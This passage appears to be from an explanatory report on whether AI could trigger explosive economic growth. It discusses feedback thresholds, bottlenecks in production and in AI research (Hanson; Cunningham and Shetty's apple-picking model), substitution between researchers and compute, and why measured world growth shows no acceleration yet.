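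The world economy is much further from a feedback threshold than AI research is. More capable AI could raise output, which could pay for the computing power to make AI more capable still. With the value of 6.5 that Cunningham and colleagues use, and leaving out the effects of better algorithms and more data, each index point would have to raise world output by about 15 per cent for this loop to sustain itself. In a survey they cite, executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 per cent over three years.

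### Could one slow step hold everything back?

Growth may stay slow even if machines do most jobs very well, because the remaining jobs become a bottleneck. Hanson made this argument in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998). He wrote that even free electricity would do little for the economy at first, because most of what consumers pay is for delivery. Cheap computers are of limited use without people who understand both computers and the business that needs them. For growth to become very fast, a technology would have to improve almost every kind of investment, including the worst one still being made.

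Suppose a product needs several steps and machines make some of them free. If those steps were half the cost, the product now costs half as much, and if they were 90 per cent, it costs a tenth as much. Better machines then lower the cost no further unless they can also do the remaining steps.

The same could happen in AI research. AI may write code quickly but still have to wait for experiments to finish, or for people to choose which experiments are worth running. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI to a robot that helps pick apples, and start from the common observation that AI picks only the low-hanging fruit. Machines that can check their own results are likely to do best at problems with clear answers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI could improve very quickly at mathematics and programming without much effect on the wider economy.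 Epoch AI's *The future of AI* adds that even millions of automated researchers might not speed up progress immediately, because only so much research can happen in parallel.

One reply is that a limited gain can still be huge. A tenfold rise in output would allow growth of 30 per cent a year for almost nine years. The bottleneck may also move, because companies have more reason to automate the remaining human jobs as those jobs become a larger part of costs.

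Hanson's later model also gives a less pessimistic result. If jobs that only people can do keep a weight of 0.05 in production, the economy doubles every 27 months, compared with 18 months if there are no such jobs. But he assumes that extra machines can always partly make up for a shortage of human work. If some human work, such as a surgeon's or a judge's, is indispensable, more computers cannot make up for a shortage of it, and growth must eventually slow to the rate at which the supply of that work grows.

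The objection is weaker if machines can easily substitute for whatever is scarce. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the main attempt to measure this for AI research, but their results were inconclusive about whether more researchers can replace computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, bottlenecks will be severe.

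### Has world growth sped up?

There is no sign of machine-driven growth in world output, which has recently grown by roughly 3 per cent a year, slightly more slowly than before 2019. At that rate, the world economy takes more than 20 years to double, whereas *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* quotes a median projection that it would start doubling every one to two years around 2025.

Epoch AI calculated in August 2026 that official figures understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points, because they miss value created by companies that design chips but do not make them, mainly Nvidia. That is a large statistical error, but tiny compared with a rise in growth from 3 per cent to 30 per cent. In the survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

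A new regime could still be too small to see. Suppose AI's contribution to world output began at 0.35 per cent, the same as AI investment's share, and doubled every year. It would add 0.35 percentage points to growth in the first year and 0.7 in the second, which is within the normal variation between good and bad years. By the fourth year it would add about 2.8 points and almost double the world's growth rate. The steady growth so far is good evidence that machines have not yet transformed the economy, but growth would look much the same if they were two years away from doing so.
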